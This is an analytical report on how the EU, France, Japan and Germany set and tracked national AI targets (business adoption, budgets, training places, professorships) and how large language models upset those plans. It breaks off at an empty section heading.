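Eurostat's series for AI use is short. The 2021, 2023 and 2025 figures appear in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The 2024 figure is the 2025 figure minus the rise of 6.5 percentage points that Eurostat announced for 2025, as reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

| Survey year | Enterprises using AI |
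|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.7% |
| 2023 | 8.1% |
| 2024 | 13.5% |
| 2025 | 20.0% |

The European Commission made its first projection in September 2023, when it had only the 2021 figure. *Communication from the Commission establishing Union-level projected trajectories for the digital targets* (2023) assumed that AI would spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it approached a ceiling. The 2021 figure gave the curve a starting point, but the Commission could not estimate speed from a single observation, so it used the speed at which firms had taken up big data between 2016 and 2020. It projected that 20% of enterprises would use AI by 2030.

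The Commission borrowed it on the reasoning that AI usually complements big data, because AI methods are well suited to analysing large data sets. That was true of the AI most firms knew in 2021, but it is much less true of a chatbot, which a firm can use to draft letters without having any data worth analysing.

AI use had barely risen by the 2023 survey. The European Commission's *Second report on the State of the Digital Decade* (2024), a press release of July 2024, then lowered the projection to 17% of businesses using AI by 2030 under current trends. The share reached 20.0% in the 2025 survey, exceeding that projection and matching the higher one from 2023 five years before 2030.

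The Commission had described the curves' 2030 values as a conservative lower bound that left out any new policy, not as its best guess, and it promised to update them as data came in. A result of 20% is consistent with a lower bound of 17%. But a lower bound that firms exceed within a year and a half does little to help a government decide how much to spend on supporting them, and "only 17%" reads like a forecast.

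New policy is also unlikely to explain the miss. The uses of AI that grew fastest between 2024 and 2025 were analysing written language, up 4.9 points, and generating written or spoken language, up 3.4 points. LLMs do both, and firms could buy them from American companies without EU help.

The Commission also estimated how long each target would take to reach if growth continued at its latest average rate. Such estimates depend heavily on which years are used to set the rate. In a simple version of the calculation, AI use would reach 75% in the 24th century if it kept rising at its 2021–2023 rate of 0.2 percentage points a year, but in 2034 at its 2024–2025 rate.

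### Where adoption could be by 2030

The latest figures can lead to the opposite mistake. If AI use keeps rising by 6.5 points a year from 20% in 2025, it would reach about 52% in 2030. If it instead keeps growing by 48% a year, the rate the Commission reports for 2025, it would reach 65% in 2028 and 96% in 2029, passing the target a year early. The same rate would give an impossible 142% in 2030, so growth has to slow before then.

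An S-shaped curve avoids that problem. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the odds of adoption (the number of firms that use AI for each firm that doesn't) grow by the same factor every year. In 2024 the odds were 13.5 to 86.5, or 0.156. In 2025 they were 20 to 80, or 0.25, which is 1.6 times as high. If they keep growing at that rate for five years, they reach about 2.64 in 2030, which corresponds to about 72% of firms.

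That calculation assumes that AI adoption can eventually reach 100% of firms. For cloud computing and big data, the Commission assumed that adoption would stop at 80%. Applying the 80% ceiling to AI, with the same starting data, lowers the 2030 result to 64%.

Repeating the exercise with the average pace over two or four years gives the following shares for 2030.

| Method | Pace of 2024–25 | Pace of 2023–25 | Pace of 2021–25 |
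|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of points each year | 52% | 50% | 35% |
| S-curve, ceiling 80% | 64% | 67% | 46% |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | 72% | 77% | 50% |
| Same percentage growth each year | Over 100% | Over 100% | 66% |

This table supports different projections depending on which years are used. The slow years before 2024 may be irrelevant because using AI then required specialists. Or the two fast years may be the exception, a single jump as firms that already worked with text all day discovered a cheap tool for it. One year's growth isn't enough to tell a lasting pace from a one-off jump, and a small error in either survey would grow over five years of extrapolation.

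Differences between sectors and countries suggest that later adopters will be slower. In 2025, more than 60% of information and communication companies used AI, as did 40% of those in professional and scientific services, but generally fewer than 12% did in construction, transport and hospitality. Adoption by country ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. For the EU as a whole to reach 75%, the average country would have to far exceed Denmark's current rate.

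On the other hand, AI tools are still getting better and cheaper, and a firm counts as an adopter if it uses just one. A builder whose office starts using AI to write quotations adds as much to the indicator as a bank that rebuilds its fraud detection around AI.

One more survey will not settle which path adoption is following either, because the projections for 2026 are close together. Based on the latest pace, the straight line gives 26.5%, the S-curves about 28% and constant growth 29.6%. The paths separate clearly only around 2028, when the straight line would be at about 40% and constant growth at 65%.

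AI use on its own has grown much faster than officials projected, but it is still well below the level needed to stay on track for their target. The Commission's method also produces an ideal path, an S-curve from 8% in 2021 to exactly 75% in 2030. If adoption is assumed to level off at 80%, that path passes through about 40% in 2025, twice the actual figure. If adoption can rise to 100%, the path passes through 30%.

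### The response to large language models

EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, when ChatGPT came out. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have regulated specific uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier ones. A model with thousands of uses has no obvious place in that scheme, so the negotiators added obligations for general-purpose models. The Act became law in June 2024. The timing was lucky, because if lawmakers had finished two years earlier, they would have had to reopen a law that companies were already preparing to follow.

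Funding came more slowly. In January 2024, fourteen months after ChatGPT's release, the Commission announced a package of nearly €4 billion for generative AI up to 2027. More than half, €2.1 billion from the Commission and the member states, was for "AI factories". These are publicly funded supercomputers equipped for AI, along with the services and training that start-ups and researchers need to use them. Another €500 million was for new applications in industry and public life, and €100 million of support for start-ups was supposed to attract €1 billion more.

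The EU already had eight supercomputers under a joint programme with the member states, three of them among the world's ten most powerful, but governments had to amend the programme's founding regulation to include the AI factories. The Commission also rewrote research calls it had already planned and directed an existing equity fund towards generative AI. It can redirect money in this way without asking for a new budget because its programmes are broad. That breadth also allows two official bodies to reach different totals for the same two years, €1.4 billion and €3 billion.

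The whole package comes to about €1 billion a year over four years, which is small beside private investment elsewhere. Venture capitalists put €55 billion into AI in the United States in 2023, €18 billion in China and €8 billion in the EU, according to OECD figures that Science|Business cites.

In 2025 the Commission turned to adoption as well as computing capacity, with its AI Continent Action Plan in April and its Apply AI Strategy in October. France and some other member states have their own adoption targets. By 2026 the emphasis had shifted again, towards reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. The Commission's current list of measures includes a Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act. The Commission also reports that demand for AI is straining computing capacity. The EU has 9% of the world semiconductor market, against a target of 20% by 2030.

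Nearly half the public funding in the member states' digital roadmaps runs out by the end of 2026. The EU's pandemic recovery fund, which supplies more than half of the €9.4 billion for AI adoption, also ends that year. If adoption keeps rising after that, it will be further evidence that subsidies were not driving it.

As written, the Digital Decade programme comes close to an adaptive strategy. Under the 2022 law, the Commission must report on progress every year and update the projected paths when technology or the economy changes. It also had to review the targets themselves by 30 June 2026 and propose new ones if necessary. The Commission has published the annual reports but has pushed back the review. In June 2025 the revision was still due in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Europe's digital decade* (2025), but a year later the Commission said it would review the targets in 2027.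 Unless lawmakers have changed the deadline, the review will be at least six months late.

The Commission wants the revision to "modernise, simplify and extend" the programme beyond 2030, according to the press release reproduced in Europalov's *Digital Decade* (2026). It could also clarify whether the 75% refers to AI or to any of the three technologies. If the Commission moves the deadline as well, it may never be determined whether the original target was met.

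## France: a budget redirected after ChatGPT

France has carried out its AI strategy in phases. The first, from 2018 to 2022, mainly funded research. The government announced the second in November 2021 but did not start most of it until 2023, so when ChatGPT arrived, it had not yet spent most of the money and could still redirect it. A third phase began in February 2025. The fullest account is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes.

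### A first phase centred on research

The strategy followed a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani. In March 2018 the president promised action on research and higher education, access to data, help for the industries most affected by AI, and ethical rules. The budget covered a narrower range. The table gives the court's figures in millions of euros. Money is committed once the state has bound itself to pay it.

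| Area | Planned | Committed |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Support for the economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education below doctoral level | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The state committed 83% of the planned total, but that figure doesn't show how much the allocation changed. Research got a third more than planned, support for the economy got less than a third of its planned budget, and courses below doctoral level got nothing.

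Even these figures are approximate. Officials had great difficulty reconstructing the accounts for the court, mostly because they could not tell how much of various general funds belonged to the AI strategy. Other official figures differ. The Ministère de l'Économie's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), the press kit that launched the second phase, lists €1,342 million of public money for the first phase, including €46 million for higher education, where the court found none. The OECD's *National Strategy on AI* (2025) gives a budget of €1.85 billion.

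The money paid for four interdisciplinary research institutes and for Jean Zay, a public supercomputer whose capacity grew from 16 to 37 petaflops by 2022 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). After each expansion, users still asked for more than the machine could provide. An international jury picked the institutes in April 2019, but they only started work in 2021, and the Cour des comptes thinks the delay put their chosen lines of research at risk of becoming obsolete.

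French researchers knew about large language models early on. The BigScience project produced one, Bloom, which the court considers similar in performance to OpenAI's GPT-3. But France had not planned for a product like ChatGPT, and nobody brought together the companies and money needed to turn Bloom into one.

In April 2023 the court published an evaluation of the research part of this phase. It concluded that the priority given to research had kept France from falling behind, but that funding was too short-term and officials had gradually stopped tracking their own indicators. In 2025 the court reported that the government had carried out four of the seven recommendations fully and two partly. The government had not acted on the remaining one, to forecast how many teachers and researchers with AI training the country would need.

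### What became of the indicators for 2025

For the second phase, the Ministère de l'Économie published eleven "success indicators for 2025". Several concern embedded AI, which runs inside devices such as cars and industrial machines, and frugal AI, which is designed to use little energy. The government did not evaluate the phase before starting the next one, so the results below come from scattered findings in the court's 2025 report.

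| Indicator | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Train and fund at least 2,000 undergraduates, 1,500 master's students and 200 extra doctorates a year | Officials switched in 2024 to counting everyone trained through the strategy | Replaced before its date |
| Place at least one institution in the top international ranks | Officials switched in 2024 to the country's rank | Replaced before its date |
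| Recruit 15 world-class foreign scientists by January 2024 | No published count; a €40 million scheme for research chairs slipped to the third phase | Not measurable |
| Capture 10–15% of the world market for embedded AI | No published market share; the court calls the situation "fragile" | Not measurable |
| Support 10 frugal AI projects | About a dozen local authorities are developing or using frugal systems | Probably met |
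| Launch 4 demonstration projects in cars, aviation, industry and energy by the end of 2022 | The main call for embedded AI apparently committed its first money in May 2023 | Probably missed |
| Deliver 3 or 4 shared software platforms of European scale | At least one, DeepGreen, is under way, with uncertain impact | Not measurable |
| Develop free software for data science, machine learning and robotics | €7.9 million went mainly to scikit-learn, a widely used library; robotics is still an ambition | Not measurable |
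| Take part in several European AI test facilities | France won a place in all five calls | Met |
| Triple the number of start-ups created by the end of 2023 | The number of AI start-ups doubled between 2021 and 2025 | Not measurable |
| Help 400 small and mid-sized firms adopt AI by 2025 | About 700 began a diagnosis of their needs, and about 120 went on to plan a project | Overshot or missed, depending on what counts as help |

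(The court's report dates the first embedded-AI commitment to May 2003, evidently a misprint for 2023.)

The target of 400 firms measured participation in IA Booster, a programme run by the public investment bank Bpifrance, but not the programme's impact. IA Booster exceeded the target by 75% despite the government cutting its budget from €25 million to €10 million, though only if firms count once they start a diagnosis. Bpifrance had also planned to help firms try out the systems they had chosen, but had no money to do so. The national coordinator's office considers the programme's impact limited because advising firms one at a time cannot reach very many of them.

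The start-up target is ambiguous in another way, because it may refer to the number founded each year. In that case, the total could double even if the annual number tripled. Going from about 500 start-ups to 1,000 in four years takes an average net gain of 125 a year, but the ministry gave no earlier rate for comparison.

The embedded AI target was a range, 10–15%. The range did not help account for uncertainty, because the ministry had defined neither the market nor France's share at the start.

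None of these targets became meaningless because of LLMs. Officials could still have counted the foreign scientists and the students in 2025.

### How the money moved

In late 2021, officials designing the phase's main research programme consulted scientists widely, but generative AI did not emerge as a priority. The programme focused on trustworthy AI, frugal and embedded AI, and the mathematics behind them. The Cour des comptes says the government had not anticipated generative AI.

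By early 2023, officials thought France depended almost completely on foreign technology for generative AI. They made it a fourth priority, alongside research and training, embedded and trustworthy AI, and adoption by firms. They had to find the money within France 2030, the government's general investment plan, which was also under budget pressure. The largest scheme, a network of university centres called IA Clusters, went from €450 million over seven years to €360 million over five. IA Booster lost its €15 million, and officials stopped other schemes they found unconvincing.

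In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, the government announced the first measures for generative AI: €58 million for openly shared models, data and tools, €40 million to extend Jean Zay, and €10 million for the engineers who help people use it. It committed the Jean Zay money that December, a month before the European Commission announced its own package, but did not commit the €58 million until June 2024. As of June 2025, it had still not committed a further €27 million to get companies using generative AI.

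The redirection was possible partly because the rest of the phase was so late. Of the schemes for which the court gives dates, only two had committed any money by the end of 2022. IA Clusters, announced in November 2021, committed its first money three years later. The court rightly treats these delays as a fault, but signing the contracts on time would have left much less money to redirect. The money was available by luck, since nobody had held it back in case the technology changed.

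The final budget was as follows, in millions of euros, with commitments and payments up to 30 June 2025.

| Priority | Budget | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 688 | 525 | 136 |
| Embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI | 221 | 185 | 95 |
| Generative AI | 136 | 109 | 50 |
| Adoption by firms | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Total | 1,055 | 830 | 289 |

So with the phase in its last year, the state had paid out 27% of the budget.

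The court describes the total as a third below the €1.5 billion of state money announced in 2021, but this may overstate the cut. The final figure covers only France 2030, while the original sum, according to the ministry's breakdown, included €288 million that was to come from ministries' ordinary budgets, the EU and local authorities. Without that €288 million, the announced sum is about €1,257 million and the cut is 16%.

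On this narrower comparison, the older priorities lost about €338 million, of which €136 million went to generative AI and about €202 million to general savings. On the court's comparison, the savings are even larger. ChatGPT changed the plan's direction, but the original priorities lost more money to budget cuts than to generative AI.

### What the redirection achieved

The Cour des comptes calls the turn to generative AI a success. At the start of 2023, France had one company working on such models, and within months it had about ten, covering text, images, voice and software agents. France is one of seven countries with a model among the world's top 200, and several rankings put it first in Europe for generative AI, ahead of the United Kingdom. French AI start-ups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024.

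The money can explain little of this. By mid-2025 the state had paid €50 million for generative AI, almost €40 million of it for Jean Zay. The companies that emerged in 2023 did so before the state had committed anything under the €58 million call. The court gives some credit to the national coordinator, who met many founders before they had set up their companies or chosen to base them in France. These meetings could have mattered a great deal at very little cost, though it is hard to know what the founders would have done without them.

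The computing investment is easier to trace. Jean Zay's capacity more than tripled, to 126 petaflops, for about €45 million, including €5 million from Genci, the national body for high-performance computing. Demand is still more than five times what the machine can supply.

The phase disappointed most on business adoption. Officials came to regard spreading AI through the economy as its main purpose, but gave adoption by firms only €10 million, about 1% of the budget, because they expected successful French start-ups to spread AI more widely than subsidised advice to individual firms could. The court found that adoption had not accelerated as hoped. Yet it also cites a Microsoft study that ranks France among the five countries where AI use is most widespread, and attributes this partly to informal channels. People in France, as in the rest of the EU, took up AI largely without the help of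 public programmes.

### Four new indicators

In 2024 the government adopted four indicators for the strategy, following the court's advice from the year before.

| Indicator | 2025 | 2030 | Kind of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a degree or certificate in AI through schemes the strategy funds | 50,000 | 400,000 | Output |
| World ranking of French research institutions in AI | – | First in the EU | Rank |
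| Money raised by French AI start-ups | – | First in the EU | Rank |
| Firms with more than ten people using AI built or adapted for them | 7% | 20% | Outcome |
| Firms with more than ten people using off-the-shelf AI | 15% | 40% | Outcome |

The last two rows are parts of one indicator. Separating them is better than giving a single figure for "using AI". Even if no firm did both, the 2030 values would add up to only 60%, well below the EU's target of 75%.

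The training indicator is probably less demanding than it first appears. The universities in IA Clusters already trained 39,200 people in AI in 2023, before the scheme had committed any money. If everyone who graduates from a funded centre counts, that one year's total is 78% of the 2025 figure. The clusters aim to train 101,600 people a year by 2030, and at that rate they would train 400,000 in four years.

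The start-up indicator could improve because investors lost interest in a German competitor, or worsen because of one very large deal in another member state.

### Steering by experts

The national coordinator did not use these indicators much. According to the Cour des comptes, the coordinator relied more on consulting senior experts than on indicators that could quickly become outdated. The four indicators are updated once a year and serve mainly to communicate results.

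The speed of the change in 2023 supports this way of working, because an official who waited for annual data on generative AI would have lost a year. But experts were also consulted in 2021, when generative AI did not emerge as a priority. They were useful for responding to the change after it happened, but no better than anyone else at predicting it.

The coordinator steers by personal contact, so the steering also depends on who holds the post, and the coordinator has essentially one deputy as staff. The court found that two large first-phase challenge programmes, on medical diagnosis and on making AI systems reliable, lost momentum when the people coordinating them left, and that nobody then properly tracked the money or the results.

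The court wants a thorough evaluation of both phases, leading to performance indicators that officials could use to adjust the strategy. The government started the second phase without evaluating the first, and the third without evaluating either. In 2023 it asked a commission on AI to work out how the strategy should adapt to generative AI, according to a hearing in the Assemblée nationale. The commission reported in March 2024, but it did not set out to evaluate past spending.

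In the first phase, companies and public bodies sponsored a dozen "AI Challenges", a small programme to develop solutions to their problems. The economy ministry later evaluated the programme and found that sponsors used the resulting technology in only about one case in ten. Expert advice about where AI was heading would not have revealed this, and the finding still held after ChatGPT appeared.

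### From 13th to 5th in a year

The Cour des comptes cites France's rise in the Global AI Index as evidence that the country was advancing in AI research and training. France ranked 13th in the edition the Cour dates to September 2024 and 5th in the one it dates to September 2025.

Research capacity does not change fast enough to explain France's jump in rank. IA Clusters, the largest research scheme, had paid out only €61 million by June 2025, and its managers expect to measure the first results in 2026. The jump may reflect the new generative AI companies, a change in the index's method, or scores so close that a small gain moves a country past several others, but the rank alone does not show which.

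If France had promised in 2023 to be in the top ten, it would have missed that target in the first of these editions and met it comfortably in the second. Officials still chose this index as one of two for their 2024 ranking indicator. France's position changed more slowly in the other, Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy ranking, where it rose from fifth in 2021 to third in 2023 on research, training and infrastructure.

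### The third phase

Another surprise, DeepSeek, preceded the third phase, which the government launched in February 2025 around a summit in Paris. In the foreword to the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the prime minister likened DeepSeek to a Chinese meteorite that appeared in the sky at the end of January. The phase has four priorities: computing capacity, talent, wider use of AI, and trustworthy AI. The headline figure was €109 billion of private investment, mostly for data centres.

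Public money was much scarcer. The state had committed about €250 million a year in the first phase and €280 million a year in the second, and the Cour des comptes judged that the amounts announced for the third were far lower. Some of that money was not new, since the €40 million for research chairs came from the second phase and another €170 million came from an existing cloud computing strategy.

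The French government revised its adoption targets in July 2025 with *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"), a plan it presented as the latest part of its strategy. By 2030, it wants all large companies, 80% of small and mid-sized firms and 50% of the very smallest to use AI. The 80% target in effect doubles the 40% target for off-the-shelf AI that the government had set for 2030 about a year earlier. The government estimated that 13% of small and mid-sized firms were already using AI, so that share would have to rise by more than 13 percentage points a year, twice the increase across the EU in 2025.

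*Osez l'IA* also assumes that AI will raise productivity by 20% per firm. Eight months earlier, the Treasury had considered it too soon to quantify AI's economic effects, according to a rapporteur at a meeting of parliament's science and technology office (OPECST, *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »*, 2024). At the same meeting, the office's vice-president, Pierre Henriet, said that a technological revolution had occurred within six years of the Villani report and that another might follow in the next six.

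The court asked the government to create a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister by the end of 2025 and to adopt a new strategy by February 2026. But the coordinator's post was empty from July 2025 to March 2026, according to *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question from the right-wing MP Antoine Valentin to the minister for AI, published on 14 July 2026. The arrival of a new coordinator suggests that the government had kept the old arrangement, at least temporarily. Valentin also cites a further €655 million from France 2030, announced in June 2026.

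Valentin asked the minister for a target-by-target account of the first two phases, and specifically mentioned the target of a 10–15% share of the embedded AI market. The minister had not answered a week later, but that is too short a delay to be meaningful. A good answer would be hard to write without a definition of that market or a starting figure.

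## Japan and Germany: targets for training people and hiring professors

France replaced its yearly graduate targets in 2024, a year before they fell due. Japan set similar targets in 2019 and kept them until their deadline in 2025. Germany promised in 2018 to create 100 AI professorships and spend €3 billion. Governments largely control courses and posts, so these should have been among the easier targets to meet.

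### How Japan chose its numbers

The Japanese government's Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council set the following training targets for 2025 in *AI Strategy 2019* (2019). The strategy's footnotes explain most of them.

| Group | People a year | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| High-school leavers with basic literacy in maths, data science and AI | 1 million | Everyone who graduates |
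| Students at universities and colleges of technology with introductory skills | 500,000 | Everyone who graduates |
| Students able to apply AI in their own field | 250,000 | All 160,000 in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine, plus 30% of the 370,000 in humanities and social sciences |
| Experts | 2,000 | Japan has about 6,000 companies with capital of at least 1 billion yen |
| Top-class experts, included in the 2,000 | 100 | Japan has about 500 industries |
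| Working adults offered training | 1 million | A quarter of the workforce over ten years, minus new graduates |

The sum for the third row comes to about 270,000, which the council rounded down to 250,000. An article reproduced by the Science & Technology Office Tokyo, *Japan aims to produce 250,000 AI experts a year*, gives a different breakdown, with only 70,000 liberal arts students out of 420,000, so the other fields would have to supply 180,000. Since both breakdowns lead to the same total, the total may well have been chosen first.

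These numbers are shares of groups that already existed, and none depends on a forecast of what AI would be able to do. So LLMs could only change the value of the training, not make the numbers too high or too low as they did with the EU's projections for business adoption.

The Japan Times (2019) reported criticism that Japan's training target of 250,000 people was unrealistic because there were too few teachers. At the time, only 2,800 students a year were completing master's degrees in AI research.

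### Places, people and skills

The government accredits programmes that universities and colleges of technology teach for credit as part of their normal curriculum. A consortium of universities, organised in nine regional blocks, spreads curricula and teaching materials. The 2019 strategy also proposed considering such courses when awarding grants to universities, and getting employers to ask about them on job application forms.

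Japan certifies education programmes in mathematics, data science and AI at two levels. The education publisher Obunsha's *2025年度 数理・データサイエンス・AI 教育プログラム認定校公表* (2025) explains that the literacy level covers how data affects society, how to read and handle data, and the ethical and legal pitfalls of using data and AI. The applied level teaches students to extract meaning from data and use AI on problems in their own subject. The education minister designates especially good programmes as "Plus".

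The table shows the number of accredited programmes each August and, where known, how many students in each year group could take them. The first two rows come from the education ministry (MEXT), in *AI戦略2019と数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定制度について* (2023) and an update that October. The economy ministry (METI) published the later figures in the 2024 and 2025 editions of *数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定制度*.

| August | Literacy programmes | Literacy places | Applied programmes | Applied places |
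|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 217 | – | 68 | – |
| 2023 | 382 | – | 147 | – |
| 2024 | 494 | 500,000 | 243 | 190,000 |
| 2025 | 592 | 550,000 | 366 | 250,000 |
| Target for 2025 | – | 500,000 | – | 250,000 |

Japan therefore had enough literacy places a year early and enough applied places on time. The critics in 2019 were wrong, at least about capacity. The two columns of places can't be added, because the same student may take both levels.

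However, the number of places does not show how many people were trained. Suppose a university opens an optional AI course to all 2,000 students in each year, and 250 of them pass. It would have 2,000 places but only 250 people trained. The 2019 targets were for people who had acquired the skills, so the figures for places show only that Japan could have met the target. Without a national count of completions, the verdict on people trained is "not measurable". The verdict on the 2,000 experts is also "not measurable", because the scheme accredits only the two lower levels.

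The council wanted "all" students to gain introductory skills, and took this to mean about 500,000 a year. But 627,000 people entered university in 2021, according to Imagawa (2026), an education ministry official. Even the capacity of 550,000 places would cover only 88% of them. Because the population is shrinking, the ministry expects only 460,000 entrants by 2040, when a fixed target of 500,000 would exceed the whole intake.

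The best evidence on skills is a national survey of second-year and final-year university students, which MEXT and its research institute ran between October 2024 and March 2025. It asked students what they had gained from their degrees. About nine in ten said they had gained knowledge of their own subject, but 47% said they had gained little or no knowledge or skill in maths, statistics and data science. That is a poor result, given that the first courses had been accredited three years earlier and places were available for most students.

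Around 130,000 of roughly a million students replied to the survey, and they may not be typical. They also assessed themselves, and students who have learned a little statistics may be more aware of what they don't know than students who have learned none. Still, the 47% figure is hard to reconcile with nearly everyone learning the basics.

Imagawa also cites the 2025 digital competitiveness ranking from IMD, a Swiss business school. Japan came 30th of 69 overall, 65th for digital and technological skills and 67th for the use of big data and analytics. These rankings are weak evidence about the courses, because most Japanese workers left education before the government accredited any of them.

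### Revisions, and an objective for crises

Japan's 2019 AI strategy noted that disruptive innovations had been defying "conventional projections of advances". It set up a stream of research with no restrictions on content, because many breakthroughs come from areas nobody has prioritised. It was less fortunate in concentrating on AI for physical work such as manufacturing, farming and medicine, where Japan had expertise and data. It left services that exist almost entirely online, which later included ChatGPT, as "a subject for future study".

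Japan's government revised the strategy in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The 2022 text from the Cabinet Office kept the purpose and principles of 2019 and added an objective on imminent crises, such as pandemics and large-scale disasters. Few national AI strategies name specific shocks. But the objective covers how AI could help Japan in an emergency, not what to do if something disrupts the strategy itself, such as a new chatbot that makes much of a training course outdated.

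Japan first responded to LLMs in 2023, with a new AI Strategy Council and an issues paper. In 2025 parliament passed an AI law that requires the government to have a basic plan, and the Cabinet adopted the first one on 23 December. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct*, a draft set targets of raising the share of the public using AI to 50% at first and eventually to 80%. In Japan, 26.7% of people had used generative AI, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. The targets have no deadlines, so nobody will be able to show that the government missed them unless it adds dates.

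The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), an English translation of Japan's first plan, sets the overall aim of becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The Cabinet Office (2026) had a new version by 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. Frequent revision is fairly easy under the law because the Cabinet adopts the plan without a vote in parliament. This is better than waiting for a crisis, though a review every few months could leave ministries little time to carry anything out.

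The training targets stayed the same while the government revised the strategy around them several times. It repeated them in a later strategy for regional digital development, and MEXT (2026) was still presenting the 2019 numbers in March 2026, after the year they were due. This makes Japan's record easier to judge than France's, but the government did not publicly ask during those revisions whether 250,000 was still the right number.

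### Germany's hundred professors

Germany's first strategy dates from November 2018. The Gulf Times reported that Chancellor Angela Merkel promised €3 billion in federal money and posts for 100 new AI professors. She also expected private investors to add at least twice as much as the public sector.

Progress was slow at first. After a year, Bitkom (2019), the digital industry's association, complained that universities had advertised only 30 of the 100 posts. In September 2020 the research minister listed 28 professorships to a parliamentary committee, according to a later answer by the federal government (Bundesregierung). The government declared the goal reached on 6 May 2022, the date given in a question in the Deutscher Bundestag. The OECD accepts that date and counts 150 additional professorships funded by 2023.

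By that count, Germany had 50% more posts than its target two years before the deadline. Most of the professors needed for this were in place, or their posts were at least funded, before ChatGPT was released.

Whether those posts were filled is less certain. VDE dialog (2022), an electrical engineers' magazine, reported the May announcement under the heading "Only 15 of 100 AI professorships filled" and said it was unclear whether the government's count referred to the kind of professors the field most needed. Researchers it interviewed wanted people who would teach as well as do research, and said that some of the new AI centres had only a handful of professors. Years can pass between funding a post, advertising it and having someone start teaching, and the official announcement did not make clear which of these stages the 100 referred to.

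It is also hard to say which professorships count as "additional". Bitkom's *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (2020) estimated that German universities already had at least 200 AI professors, so the federal promise meant an increase of up to half. But the states were hiring as well. Mehring (2025), Bavaria's digital minister, reports 134 AI professorships under the state's own programme, more than the original target for the whole country. And when a federal professorship goes to a researcher from another German university, the number of AI researchers in Germany doesn't grow unless the old university finds a replacement. The 30 posts planned under the Humboldt programme avoid this problem because they are meant to bring in people from abroad.

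The German federal government did not fully control its target for hiring professors. Universities are mainly the responsibility of the states, as the government reminded parliament when MPs asked about AI in higher education (Bundesregierung, 2024). It could pay for professors, but the universities had to find and appoint them.

### Five billion euros, of which two were spent

In December 2020 the German government updated its strategy and raised the promised funding from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025. The extra €2 billion came from an economic stimulus package. The OECD describes the update as a response to recent developments, especially the pandemic, and to concerns about sustainability and climate.

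In March 2024 the Bundesregierung (2024) gave parliament an account of the money.

| Stage | € billion | Share of the €5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Promised by 2025 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Made available | 3.5 | 70% |
| Spent or contractually committed | 3.01 | 60% |
| Spent | 1.97 | 39% |

The €3.5 billion consisted of the full €2 billion from the pandemic stimulus package and €500 million from each of the 2019, 2020 and 2021 budgets. Those three yearly instalments came to half of what the government had originally promised, and the €1.5 billion shortfall equals three more.

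To keep its promise, Germany would have had to spend another €3 billion in 2024 and 2025, or about €1.5 billion a year. It had averaged about €400 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Spending did seem to be speeding up. The AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2023) put the total at €1.28 billion in May 2023, which implies that the government spent almost €700 million over the next eight months, but even that pace would have been too slow to meet the target.

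There is no final figure for the end of 2025. Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network that publishes the ministry's data, still showed the January 2024 total on a page that cites a September 2025 paper. The German government almost certainly missed the target by its own definition, though a broader definition could give a better result. It has also told parliament that it invested €1.54 billion in AI in 2022 and 2023, which includes money beyond the additional funds set aside for the strategy.

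The two German targets had very different results, although both were for inputs. Each professorship can be announced individually, and 100 of them cost little compared with €5 billion. Meeting the spending target required parliament to approve money every year, ministries to design programmes and applicants to carry out projects. KI Bundesverband complained in 2023 that Germany had plenty of good strategy papers but was bad at implementing them.

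### Germany after 2022

The government was discussing AI policy at a senior level in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. By the end of February 2024 it had held further meetings, workshops and two cabinet retreats at which the strategy came up, but it had not produced a new strategy. When opposition MPs asked for a timetable, it referred them to an earlier answer.

Germany's research ministry, then abbreviated BMBF, went ahead alone with an AI action plan in 2023. It promised nearly €500 million for AI in 2024, €200 million more than in 2022, with money for supercomputers and skills, according to Science|Business' *Germany promises huge boost in artificial intelligence research funding and European coordination* (2023). The plan called for Germany to be able to develop AI systems itself (BMBF, 2023). It was meant as a first step towards revising the whole strategy, but that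 revision took much longer.

New targets have since replaced the old ones. The research ministry, now called BMFTR, wants 10% of Germany's economic output to be "AI-based" by 2030, according to its leaflet (BMFTR, 2026). This outcome target will be very hard to judge. If a car factory uses AI to inspect paintwork, somebody has to decide whether to count all of the factory's output or only the value added by the inspection. The ministry's accompanying roadmap is more concrete, with dates, indicators and named ministries. One milestone is at least 100 examples of research put into practice by 2028.

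In November 2026 the German government presented another plan, for the country to become an "AI nation" by 2030. Hesse (2026), in *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden*, counts 18 key measures alongside measurable goals. But the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, which campaigns for digital rights, found mostly measures that ministries had already planned, and little new money (*Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie*, 2026).

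Unlike the earlier strategies, the new plan includes a fallback. The government intends to keep using the most capable models in the world, which for now means relying on American companies, but also to support European models in case it needs to switch. This is close to a contingency plan for an event that is easy to imagine. Its value depends on whether the European models are good enough when they are needed. That depends mainly on funding, and the group doubts there is enough.

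### Whether the skills kept their value

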